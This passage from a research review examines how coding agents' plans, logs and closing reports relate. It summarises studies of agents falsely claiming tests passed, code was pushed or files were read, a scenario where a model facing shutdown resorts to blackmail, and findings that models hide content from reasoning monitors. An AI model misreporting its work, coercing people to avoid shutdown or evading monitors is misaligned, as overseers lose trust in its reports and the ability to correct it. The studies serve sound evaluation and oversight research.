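- *Repair* = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|. It is positive when the report fits the plan better than the log, and negative when it fits the log better.

The name "repair" comes from Suchman's idea that people make their actions look planned afterwards. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and doesn't run the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 1/3. The report leaves out two of the three log entries, so omission is 2/3. Both claims in the report fit the plan but only one fits the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

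On average, reports referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.202 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The two researchers conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log.

Only 2,646 sessions had both a log and a plan that the model could extract. In these, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps, and mean divergence was 0.357. A hand check found that 33 of 171 extracted steps were not in the agent's text, so some of the abandoned steps may never have been in a plan.

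In the 2,327 sessions that also had a report, the median repair score was exactly 0 and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair scores rose with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55). The typical report was closer to the log when agents had followed the plan exactly, and closer to the plan when they had departed from it most.

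### How much the figures can support

A short report has to omit most actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. If each claim referred to a different action, the report would still omit 55 of the 59, or 93%. The median omission score was 95%, so brevity accounts for nearly all of it. The reconstruction score has the same limitation, since a flawless list of four actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59. Few readers want a list of every file the agent opened, but they do need to know if it skipped the tests. The omission score gives every log entry the same weight.

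Sorting actions into six types also hides important differences. In the dose-limit session, the plan and the log both reduce to read, write, write, execute, write, so divergence is 0, even though the agent wrote its test late and never ran the full suite. If the agent had reported "Added the dose limit and a test. All tests pass," repair would also be 0.

Part of the link between divergence and repair is built into the formulas. Repair can be positive only if the agent skips or reorders a planned step, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains anything the report shares with the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich showed that the lengths of the three sequences don't explain the link, but they didn't test for this constraint. Sorting prose by its wording could strengthen the link further. If the program mislabels "check the tests" in both the plan and the report,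 the two will look alike and the log will look different. Reports may well lean towards abandoned plans, since the agent often has the plan in its prompt when it writes the report, but the size of that lean is uncertain.

The study also doesn't establish intent. An agent might have learned in training to tell a coherent story, or it might use the plan as an outline for its summary, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their data can't distinguish these explanations. A positive repair score doesn't prove that the agent made a false statement, because the score compares only the order and type of actions.

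Divergence from the plan did not predict whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is further evidence that an agent can depart from its plan without failing. But it doesn't show that skipped steps are harmless, because developers also rewrite good code and leave bad code in place when they don't notice it. In sessions with later corrections, reports omitted 1.6 percentage points more of the log, a difference too small for a reader to notice.

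### A model that judged claims too kindly

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported. They used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command against the log, and a language model to judge most of the rest. With these two methods, they found no support for 35.3% of claims.

To test the model, the researchers hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. The model and the hand coding agreed on only 56% of the claims, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.185. The errors mostly favoured the agent. The model marked 66 of the claims as supported, while the hand coding marked 36. Only the model marked 37 of the claims as supported, and only the hand coding marked seven.

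Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3% and regard it as a lower bound. The 99 hand-coded claims don't give a better estimate, because they came only from claims the rules couldn't match, and the researchers spread the sample across the model's different verdicts. A manufacturer that wants a model to check its agents' reports should check a sample of the model's verdicts by hand in the same way, since a lenient checker would make the reports look better than they are.

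### Claims about actions and claims about outcomes

These three claims were among those that the hand coding found unsupported:

| Closing report | Execution log |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve entries that read files or searched the text of test files; no test runner |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check; no push |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspected an automated build, then file reads; no command to create a pull request |

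The last two are mainly *action claims*, in which the agent says it did something. (A push sends changes to a shared copy of the code, and a pull request asks the project to accept them.) An inspector can check an action claim by looking for the matching log entry. If the log is complete and has no such entry, the agent didn't do it in that session. A claim *not* to have done something, such as "I did not modify the config", takes more work to check because the inspector has to search the whole log for an entry that contradicts it.

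"All tests pass" is an *outcome claim*. It describes the state of the code, and a log can only provide evidence of that state. The tests might well pass even though nobody ran them, so the claim is unsupported but not necessarily false. About 32% of the claims in the reports were outcome claims, and 63% were about actions.

To check an outcome claim, an inspector needs an entry that could have revealed a failure, and then has to establish that its result supports the claim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe SWE-chat sessions in which the agent had done real work but this connection was missing:

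- An agent ran a linter and kept only the output line saying that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but the same line can appear when the linter finds errors, and a later check found one.
- An agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result belonged to the previous version, and the new one hadn't started.
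- An agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next attempt.
- An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done." It had pushed to a different place from the one the pull request was tracking, so the requested change hadn't arrived.

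A search for matching commands would have found a real entry in all four sessions. The inspector has to read the full result and check which version of the code it covers, what conditions it was produced under, and whether the agent changed anything afterwards. In the pump session, the log contains a test command followed by a pass, so "All tests pass" would seem true on a quick check. The inspector would notice the problem only by comparing the tests that ran with the tests that exist.

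Reports of passing tests when no test was run may be becoming rare. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents ran some kind of test on 99.7% of requests and the project's own suite on 85.0%. But "silent misses", the study's term for failures that the agent did not flag, were not significantly less common when the agent ran that suite or when it ended on a passing test run. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. The study still confirmed 13 exaggerated claims across its four agents, including two in which the agent claimed completion when its work passed none of the hidden tests.

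### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, at most one per session, against the conversation and tool records that came before them. One researcher annotated each report and another verified the annotations. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support, but not merely because the agent hadn't tested it. They found that 162 reports (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

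This is the best available estimate for ordinary work, though it isn't independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, which used the same collection. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. Yang and colleagues also left claims undecided when the records weren't good enough to judge them, so some of the other 273 reports may contain errors too.

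In a separate sample, they classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3%, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. In only 3.8%, the agent misreported whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. So an inspector who checked only the action claims would miss most of the problems in this sample. Part of the difference may be because users notice a feature that still fails much more easily than a command that never ran.

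Automated checking also looks more promising in Yang and colleagues' study than it did in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's validation. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, guided by their classification of errors. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make it look better than it is.

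### How misreporting appears to developers

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including many from SWE-chat. Using a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved the agent misreporting its own work, but this is not the rate of misreporting across all sessions or reports.

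Typically, the agent says that a feature works and the developer replies that it still fails. In 27.6% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, often while reporting that it had followed it. Tang and colleagues could count a misreport only if the developer noticed it and objected in the conversation. A developer who sees the pump refuse a large dose has no obvious reason to ask whether the full test suite ran, so a misreport about the tests would rarely appear in their data.

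Most of the harm Yang and colleagues observed was lost time and trust. Across all kinds of complaint, 90.5% of episodes did no damage to the software or its surroundings. Few conversations showed how the problem ended, and in those that did, the agent had usually fixed it only after the developer objected. For misreporting in particular, resolving a challenged claim took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, and one case in ten took more than half an hour.

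Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of complaints per user message fell. Other problems may have declined faster, so the growing share does not necessarily mean that agents misreported more often. When Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents built into code editors and agents that run in a terminal, neither group showed a statistically significant increase.

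### Ten announced fixes

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked ten announcements of code fixes on AITRAP, a platform where 19 AI agents work on problems. They looked for the promised protective code in the file each announcement named and did not find it in four of the ten cases.

None of those four failures clearly shows a fix that was announced but never made. In two, the code was in a different file from the one announced. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in a folder that wasn't searched. Lei and Lei couldn't reproduce the fourth, because the code was in the files they had searched. Still, a reviewer who followed the announcements would have opened the wrong file at least twice.

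Ten announcements from one platform are too few to estimate a general rate. One of the researchers also operated the account that posted them, so it is unclear how much the announcements reveal about AI agents. The recheck covered only whether the code was present, so it could confirm an action claim such as "I added the dose limit" without testing the outcome claim that the pump now refuses an overdose.

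### Do newer models report more honestly?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve recent models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on five review tasks, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each agent was asked to report how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted within each model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent or one of its helpers had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

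Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the GPT-5.6 model called luna. Readers need the information these reports omit, which wasn't the case in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's scores. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

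Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the percentages don't apply to a small job like the dose limit. They do show that capable models can misreport a feasible task when nobody has asked them to hide anything.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's tests and risks, says the model is much less likely than its predecessors to leave flaws in code unreported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says this model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than previous models, but is less honest under pressure, because it more readily follows a developer's instruction to assert something false when it judges the harm to be low. A manufacturer therefore has reason to check what its own standing instructions tell the agent to say. For the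 newer Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still lists final reports among the behaviours that developers may need to adjust.

The results depend heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to a company blog's summary of Fable 5's system card (Digital Applied, 2026). But in Smyth and colleagues' review tasks, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs. A model can be much more honest than an older one about code it has just written and still be unreliable about how much of a large job it finished.

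Training may explain some of this. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without this training, so it may still have had some effect.

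Admissions of failure have been more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but agents seem to rarely invent failures. If an agent reports that it couldn't run tests that need a physical pump, a reviewer can probably believe it, though there may be other gaps the agent didn't mention.

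## Does the plan steer the agent, or only accompany it?

A truthful closing report and a complete log show what the agent did, but not whether the plan caused it. A match between the plan and the actions is weak evidence that it did, since agents such as Devstral-small often take the usual steps without any plan. The user's request may also have caused both. If the request names the dosing module, that alone could lead the agent to put the module first in its plan and in its actions.

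To separate these possibilities, somebody has to change the plan and see whether the agent behaves differently.

### Four ways to change a plan

| Change | Example from the pump project | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the plan | Start the work with no plan in the prompt | How far behaviour with this plan differs from the agent's habits |
| Switch it for another | Replace a plan that puts the test first with one that puts the dose limit first | How far the agent's choices depend on which plan it has |
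| Edit one step | Rewrite step 4 as "Run only the new test" | How the agent responds to that text, even if it would never have written it |
| Resample | Go back to just before the plan or step and have the model write it again, many times | How much the result varies with what the model might plausibly have written |

The most direct test of causal faithfulness is to switch the agent's plan for a different one and see whether its actions change. Deleting the plan is the more obvious test, but it can lead to nearly the opposite conclusion.

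### Deleting a plan and switching it

In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents simulated tasks in customer service and everyday applications such as email and travel booking. In each task the agent had two useful things to look up, A and B, and could start with either one without changing any records. For example, one shop customer wanted to change one order and cancel another, and the agent could look up either order first.

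For each task, the researchers prepared pairs of plans that differed only in what they prioritized first. In a task about hotels in Paris, one plan began by giving priority to the hotels' "ratings" and the other to their "prices". Both plans then had the same steps, which were to compare four hotels, pick one and add a calendar reminder. The agent ran twice with each plan and once with no plan. A run normally ended at the first relevant look-up. With 160 tasks, two wordings of each pair and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 luna and GPT-5.4 mini), this came to 3,200 runs.

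On the 96 retail tasks, luna chose as follows:

| | Chose A | Chose B | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-first plan | 90.89% | 1.04% | 8.07% |
| No plan | 84.90% | 2.60% | 12.50% |
| B-first plan | 0.26% | 94.01% | 5.73% |

Deleting the A-first plan changed the share of A choices by 6 percentage points, while switching to the B-first plan changed it by 91. Li and colleagues connect the two results with an accounting identity, where p(plan) is the share of runs in which the agent chose A under that plan.

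- *Switching effect*: D = p(A-first) − p(B-first)
- *Removal effect*: R = p(A-first) − p(none)
- *Remaining gap*: G = p(none) − p(B-first)

Then D = R + G, or here 90.63 = 5.99 + 84.64. The no-plan share cancels out when R and G are added, so the identity holds however the agent behaves and isn't evidence of anything by itself. It does show why the removal effect can be so small. Luna already chose A in 84.90% of runs without a plan, so the A-first plan could have added only 15.1 points even if luna had always followed it. The "default trap" is to take a small removal effect as a sign that the agent hardly responds to priorities. Deleting the B-first plan would have given the opposite impression, since luna chose B in 94.01% of runs with that plan and 2.60% without it.

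These percentages also limit what anyone can conclude about a single run, because whether the plan made a difference depends on what it is compared with. The figures imply that, of the runs in which luna had the A-first plan and chose A, between 7% and 17% would have ended in a different choice with no plan, and more than 99% would have with the B-first plan.

The pattern was the same for both models and all three groups of tasks. Switching the plan changed the share of A choices by 67 to 99 percentage points, while deleting the A-first plan changed it by 6 to 24. But these averages can hide tasks in which the plan had no effect. In the hotel task, luna asked for prices in all five runs with the first wording, including the two in which the plan put ratings first. Someone who saw only a run with the prices-first plan would find that the plan matched the log, even though the agent also asked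 for prices with the opposite plan and with no plan.

### A default that depended on the order of a list

Luna's preference for A had a mundane source in at least some tasks. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used 40 retail and airline tasks in which A was the first record in the customer's list of orders or reservations and B was the last. They showed the agent the list in its original order or reversed, and changed nothing else. They also added a third model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

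With no plan, luna chose A in 96.7% of retail runs when A was at the top of the list, and in none when it was at the bottom. Across the three models and two kinds of task, reversing the list cut the share of A choices by 63 to 98 percentage points. The switching effect was the same in both orders, at 100 points for five of the six combinations of model and task and 96.7 points for the sixth.

The effect of removing the plan, by contrast, depended on the order of the list. For luna on retail tasks, deleting the A-first plan made a difference of 3.3 points with the original list and 100 points with the reversed one. A researcher who only tested deletion could have judged the same plan almost irrelevant or all-important, depending on how the shop sorted its orders.

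Another weakness of deletion is that it removes everything in the plan at once. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini a plan that stated no priority, the model chose A on airline tasks 26.7 points more often than with no plan, so something in the plan's general guidance had changed its behaviour.

When agents were given only the priority sentence, without the rest of the plan, switching it still moved the share of A choices by 87 to 100 points on retail and airline tasks. The large switching effects therefore show that agents obey a clear instruction about what to look at first, but they are much weaker evidence that a plan with many steps organises the work that follows. The tasks also made the instruction easy to obey, because neither order was wrong.

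### Steering without a clear benefit

In a third experiment, the agents continued to the end of 40 tasks, for 1,080 runs in total. Luna's first look-up in the retail tasks depended heavily on the plan, with a switching effect of 93.3 points. But Luna completed 80.0% of the tasks with no plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan.

Across all models and tasks, adding a plan changed the success rate by −19.4 to +8.3 points. The largest drop was Gemini's, on a set of only 12 application tasks. For the retail and airline tasks, every 95% confidence interval included or touched zero. With 15 retail and 13 airline tasks, these intervals are too wide to rule out a worthwhile benefit or real harm.

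On airline tasks, Gemini also processed about 50% more text with either plan than with none, but its success rate stayed between 30.8% and 33.3%. So a plan can steer an agent without improving the result.

### Why hand-written edits can understate a sentence's influence

Editing one step is less work than preparing a rival plan, but an agent may ignore a sentence that it would never have written itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied this problem in the reasoning that models write before they act. In its main scenario, a model working as an email assistant finds emails showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail.

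The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt, and let it continue. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or runs. For comparison, they had the model itself write many possible sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

The hand-written and borrowed sentences mostly had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. The resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model carried on as if nothing had changed after 24.5% of the hand-written sentences, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones.

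Two of their examples suggest why. In one, the model had just noted that only the executive could start the shutdown, and the researchers added "Actually, I'm not sure about this." There was nothing in particular to be unsure about, and the model went on discussing the executive's keycard. In the other, the model had been speculating that somebody else might have the passcode. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative," and the model dropped the idea. The resampled sentence fits its context better, but it is also more specific, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

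Resampling isn't always better. On mathematics problems, models ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences, compared with 9.2% of the hand-written ones, although the resampled ones had a slightly larger average effect on the next few lines.

In the pump example, suppose an inspector changes step 4 to "Run only the new test" and the agent runs the full suite anyway. The agent may have ignored the plan, or it may have read the step and treated it as a mistake. A better experiment would be to have the agent write many plans and use one in which the agent itself left out the full suite.

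Removing a sentence also may not remove its idea, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out, and counted the rounds this took. When they removed sentences only once, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important, but in runs where the idea had disappeared completely, sentences that formed a plan had more influence than most. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision. Likewise, if someone deleted an agent's plan, the agent could write an equivalent one after reading two files, and the deletion would then seem to have no effect.

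Another of their experiments separates causal faithfulness from completeness. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted growing portions of each into a prompt that had no hint. The more they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The reasoning steered the answer but left out the hint that had shaped the reasoning. A plan could do the same if the agent took an idea from a comment in the code without mentioning it.

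The method's main drawback is computing time, since the researchers ran 100 continuations for each sentence. They also studied reasoning in a few specific scenarios, which is quite different from a plan that has to last through hundreds of tool calls.

### Project Ariadne's contradictions

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, used a harsher edit. An agent built on GPT-4o answered questions in written steps. Another model rewrote one step to contradict the original, and the agent then rewrote all the later steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the similarity of the old and new answers, S, from 0 to 1. The sensitivity score is φ = 1 − S. Khanzadeh counted a violation of faithfulness when the edit was strong but the answer hardly changed. The method allows four kinds of edit at any step, but the reported experiments only reversed the logic of the first step.

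| Questions | Mean φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case the planted first step denied that humans cause global warming, but the final answer barely changed (S = 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the written steps are "Reasoning Theater" and the model answers from what it already knows.

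That may be true, but the score can't establish it. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often recognised the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer. An agent has to take a planted step into account to correct it, so an unchanged answer can mean either that the agent considered the step and rejected it or that it ignored the step. If somebody edited the pump plan so that the pump accepted doses above the maximum, a good agent would notice the conflict with the requirement and build the limit correctly, which wouldn't show that it ignores its plans.

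A changed answer is better evidence, since it suggests that the agent used the text. But two unedited runs can also differ, and Khanzadeh doesn't report by how much, so some of the 0.329 for mathematics may be ordinary variation. The sample size is also unclear, because Khanzadeh mentions both 500 questions and 30 audited pieces of reasoning, and the percentages for the three subjects can't all come from only 30. The agent answered questions without using tools, so the results are at best suggestive about plans for action.

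In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both deleting a model's reasoning and planting an error. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose the better of two actions in 400 household situations. It was right in 45.00% of them with its own reasoning and 46.25% with none, so the deletion test alone suggests that the reasoning had little effect. But when the researchers planted an argument for the worse action, accuracy fell to 2.25%.

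After being trained to compare actions, the model scored 86.50% with its own reasoning and 80.75% without it, so the reasoning now seemed to help. It also resisted the planted argument far better, scoring 50.75%. That resistance would count as a loss of faithfulness under Project Ariadne's score, even though the model apparently relied more on its own reasoning than before.

### Tests of a single past run

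An inspector usually has one finished session and wants to know what governed it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, goes back to a recorded step, has the same model choose again, and runs the session forward many times. A shift in the results suggests that the step mattered, but every later step also gets a fresh random choice, so an early step with no influence can seem important just because a decisive one comes after it. Shah therefore attributes the result to the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference. A plan comes near the start, so this rule would seldom select it even if it shaped everything afterwards.

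*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) instead reuses the original run's random numbers after the changed step, so any difference must come from the change. In an artificial chain of four steps, the two steps with no influence scored exactly zero. But the decisive step also scored zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out.

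A step also scores zero if the agent always makes the same choice there, since resampling never changes anything. This could easily happen with plans. If an agent puts "Run the full test suite" in every plan, resampling can't show whether the line matters. Testing that requires giving the agent a plan without it.

Neither method is ready for a coding session. Mahale hasn't tried his on a language model, and Shah used simulated tools, whose actions had no lasting effects. Exact replay is also difficult. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

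*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to reuse a run's randomness after somebody edits the prompt. But *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) warns against reusing it word by word, because the same words can stand for different actions in a new situation. If "choice 1" was the cautious option before the edit and the reckless one afterwards, word-by-word reuse would favour the wrong action.

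### Testing a plan that the agent wrote

Most of these experiments supplied the plan or altered the text, so they show that agents *can* respond to a plan. The Default Trap study delivered its plans through the channel developers use for instructions. An agent's own plan appears among its earlier messages, next to the exploration that led to it, and may influence the agent more or less than a plan delivered as an instruction.

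A manufacturer could test the pump agent's own plans as follows:

1. Have the agent explore the code and write its plan. At that moment, save the prompt, the files, the model version, the tools and the settings.
2. From just before the plan, have the agent write many more plans, and choose one that omits the full test suite but otherwise resembles the original.
3. Continue the session many times with the original plan, many times with the alternative, and many times with none. Put each plan where the agent's own plan was. The repeats with the original plan show how much the agent varies anyway.
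4. In each log, look for a full test run after the last edit, and note whether the agent added the missing step back to its plan.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the agent runs the full suite in 90% of sessions with the original plan and 75% with the alternative, the manufacturer would need about 100 runs with each plan to detect the difference reliably. If the rates are 90% and 5%, fewer than ten with each would usually be enough.

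Randomising interventions during live sessions would avoid the need for replay. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) had a harness decide at random, at each eligible point in a run, whether to intervene, for example by having a tool call reviewed before it took effect. From many runs, they estimated the average effect of a review for each kind of action. They didn't study plans, but a harness could also hide or show the agent's plan at random points, preferably on low-risk work. The analysis would have to account for later steps, because hiding the plan once may matter little if the agent sees it again two steps later.

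Both designs estimate how an agent tends to use its plans, not what governed the session in the manufacturer's files, but the estimate still helps the manufacturer decide what to rely on. If the agent runs the full test suite just as often when its plan omits that step, then including the step isn't what makes the agent run the tests. If the agent often skips the suite even when the plan includes it, the manufacturer should have the harness run the tests instead.

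## Can written reasoning or internal activity show whether a plan was used?

Swapping plans shows only how an agent tends to behave. The session itself might contain more direct evidence that the agent used its plan. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers with access to a model can record the numbers it computes to choose each action.

### What written reasoning can leave out

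Written reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, is text that a model produces on the way to an answer or a tool call. A plan covers the whole task, while the reasoning usually concerns the next decision. Suppose the pump agent reasons, just before a test run, "Step 4 of my plan is the full suite." This does not by itself show that the plan caused the run.

Two papers from 2023 are the usual reasons for caution about written reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added a bias to multiple-choice prompts, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the answer was always (A). The models shifted towards the biased answer and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes in it, and found that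 the effect on the final answer varied greatly between tasks. Stated reasons can therefore omit what led to an answer, and the answer may not depend on them much. For example, the pump agent might run the full suite because of an instruction in the test folder, and mention the plan only because it is also in the prompt.

Incomplete reasoning can still be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, recommends reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, but calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later study, found that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those given only the actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

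### Less on the page in late 2026

By December 2026 the method looked more fragile. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

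A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), summarises the tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model tested earlier had managed only 6-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute didn't measure how often models do this without being told.

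In early 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning contained, and treated this as good news for monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026) reported that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text can also do more without written reasoning. It also reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

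For an inspector, this mostly weakens the evidence from reasoning that never mentions the plan. A dose limit is a small task, and a strong model may be able to decide what to do about the tests without writing anything, so the plan may still have mattered.

The reader an agent expects can also affect what it writes. 凤凰网 describes a test in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less when told that a monitor was watching. Reasoning written with an inspector in mind is closer to a closing report than to a private note. But when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, their reasoning remained transparent. Such transparency gives an inspector something specific to look for.

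The decline may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The training improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. Whether it would do the same for the largest commercial models is unknown.

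### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into short pieces called *tokens* and represents each one as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates them using information from earlier in the text. The list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each hidden state has 8,192 numbers. A person can't identify a plan just by looking at these numbers.

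Researchers therefore use *probes*, which are small statistical models that predict a fact from hidden states. To train a probe, they record hidden states in many situations where they already know the fact, such as whether a character in a game is holding a key. They then test it on new situations. If its predictions are accurate, the fact is *decodable* from the hidden states.

A fact that can be decoded from a model's internal activity may play no part in its decision. A thermometer on the infusion pump's casing could detect whether the motor is running, even though the warmth doesn't drive the motor. To find out whether a hidden state matters, researchers have to change it during a run, which is called an *activation intervention*, and see whether the agent acts differently.

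### Replaying a session without its plan

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for a plan's influence in the hidden states of agents doing the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. They used a method they call *replay pairing*:

1. Before the agent's second action, they asked it for a step-by-step plan. The request and the plan, together called the *plan exchange*, stayed in its prompt for the rest of the task.
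2. They recorded the agent's hidden states just before each action.
3. They then fed the same model the same session without the plan exchange. It received the original actions and observations in the original order, so the two histories couldn't drift apart. Whatever the model would have done next, they threw away.
4. At each action, they compared the hidden states from the two versions.

Their measure is *contrast* = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B), where h_A is the hidden state with the plan exchange, h_B is the one without it, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Contrast is 0 when the two states point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, if each state had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25 and a contrast of 0.04.

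Over 80 tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the contrast averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. Before the plan, when the two histories were identical, it was practically zero, as expected. The drop was about fourfold for all six types of household task. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, over 20 tasks, the contrast fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

In 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, the contrast grew instead, reaching about 0.13 by the latest actions measured. Llama's had fallen to about the same level, so the plan exchange didn't necessarily affect Qwen3 more in the end. Any direct comparison is doubtful because the models differ and Qwen3's sessions were longer, but the early drop clearly doesn't happen in all agents.

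### Why fading isn't forgetting

The contrast measures the effect of the whole exchange, not just the plan's content. One history contains an extra question and answer, which makes it longer and changes the positions of its later tokens. To separate these effects, Mehta and Datta would need further versions, such as one with filler of the same length in place of the plan and one with the plan's steps shuffled.

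A bigger problem starts after the first action. The agent wrote its response with the plan in its context, and the replay includes that response. If the agent wrote "The mug is clean, so next I go to the coffee machine," the version without a plan now contains part of the plan. This could make the two hidden states more alike even if the one computed with the plan still holds all its information about the plan.

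Reasoning models make this worse because they restate their plans more often. Mehta and Datta deleted the reasoning from only the version without the plan, which made the two versions differ even before the plan (a contrast of 0.0199 at one layer). A fair test has to delete the reasoning from both.

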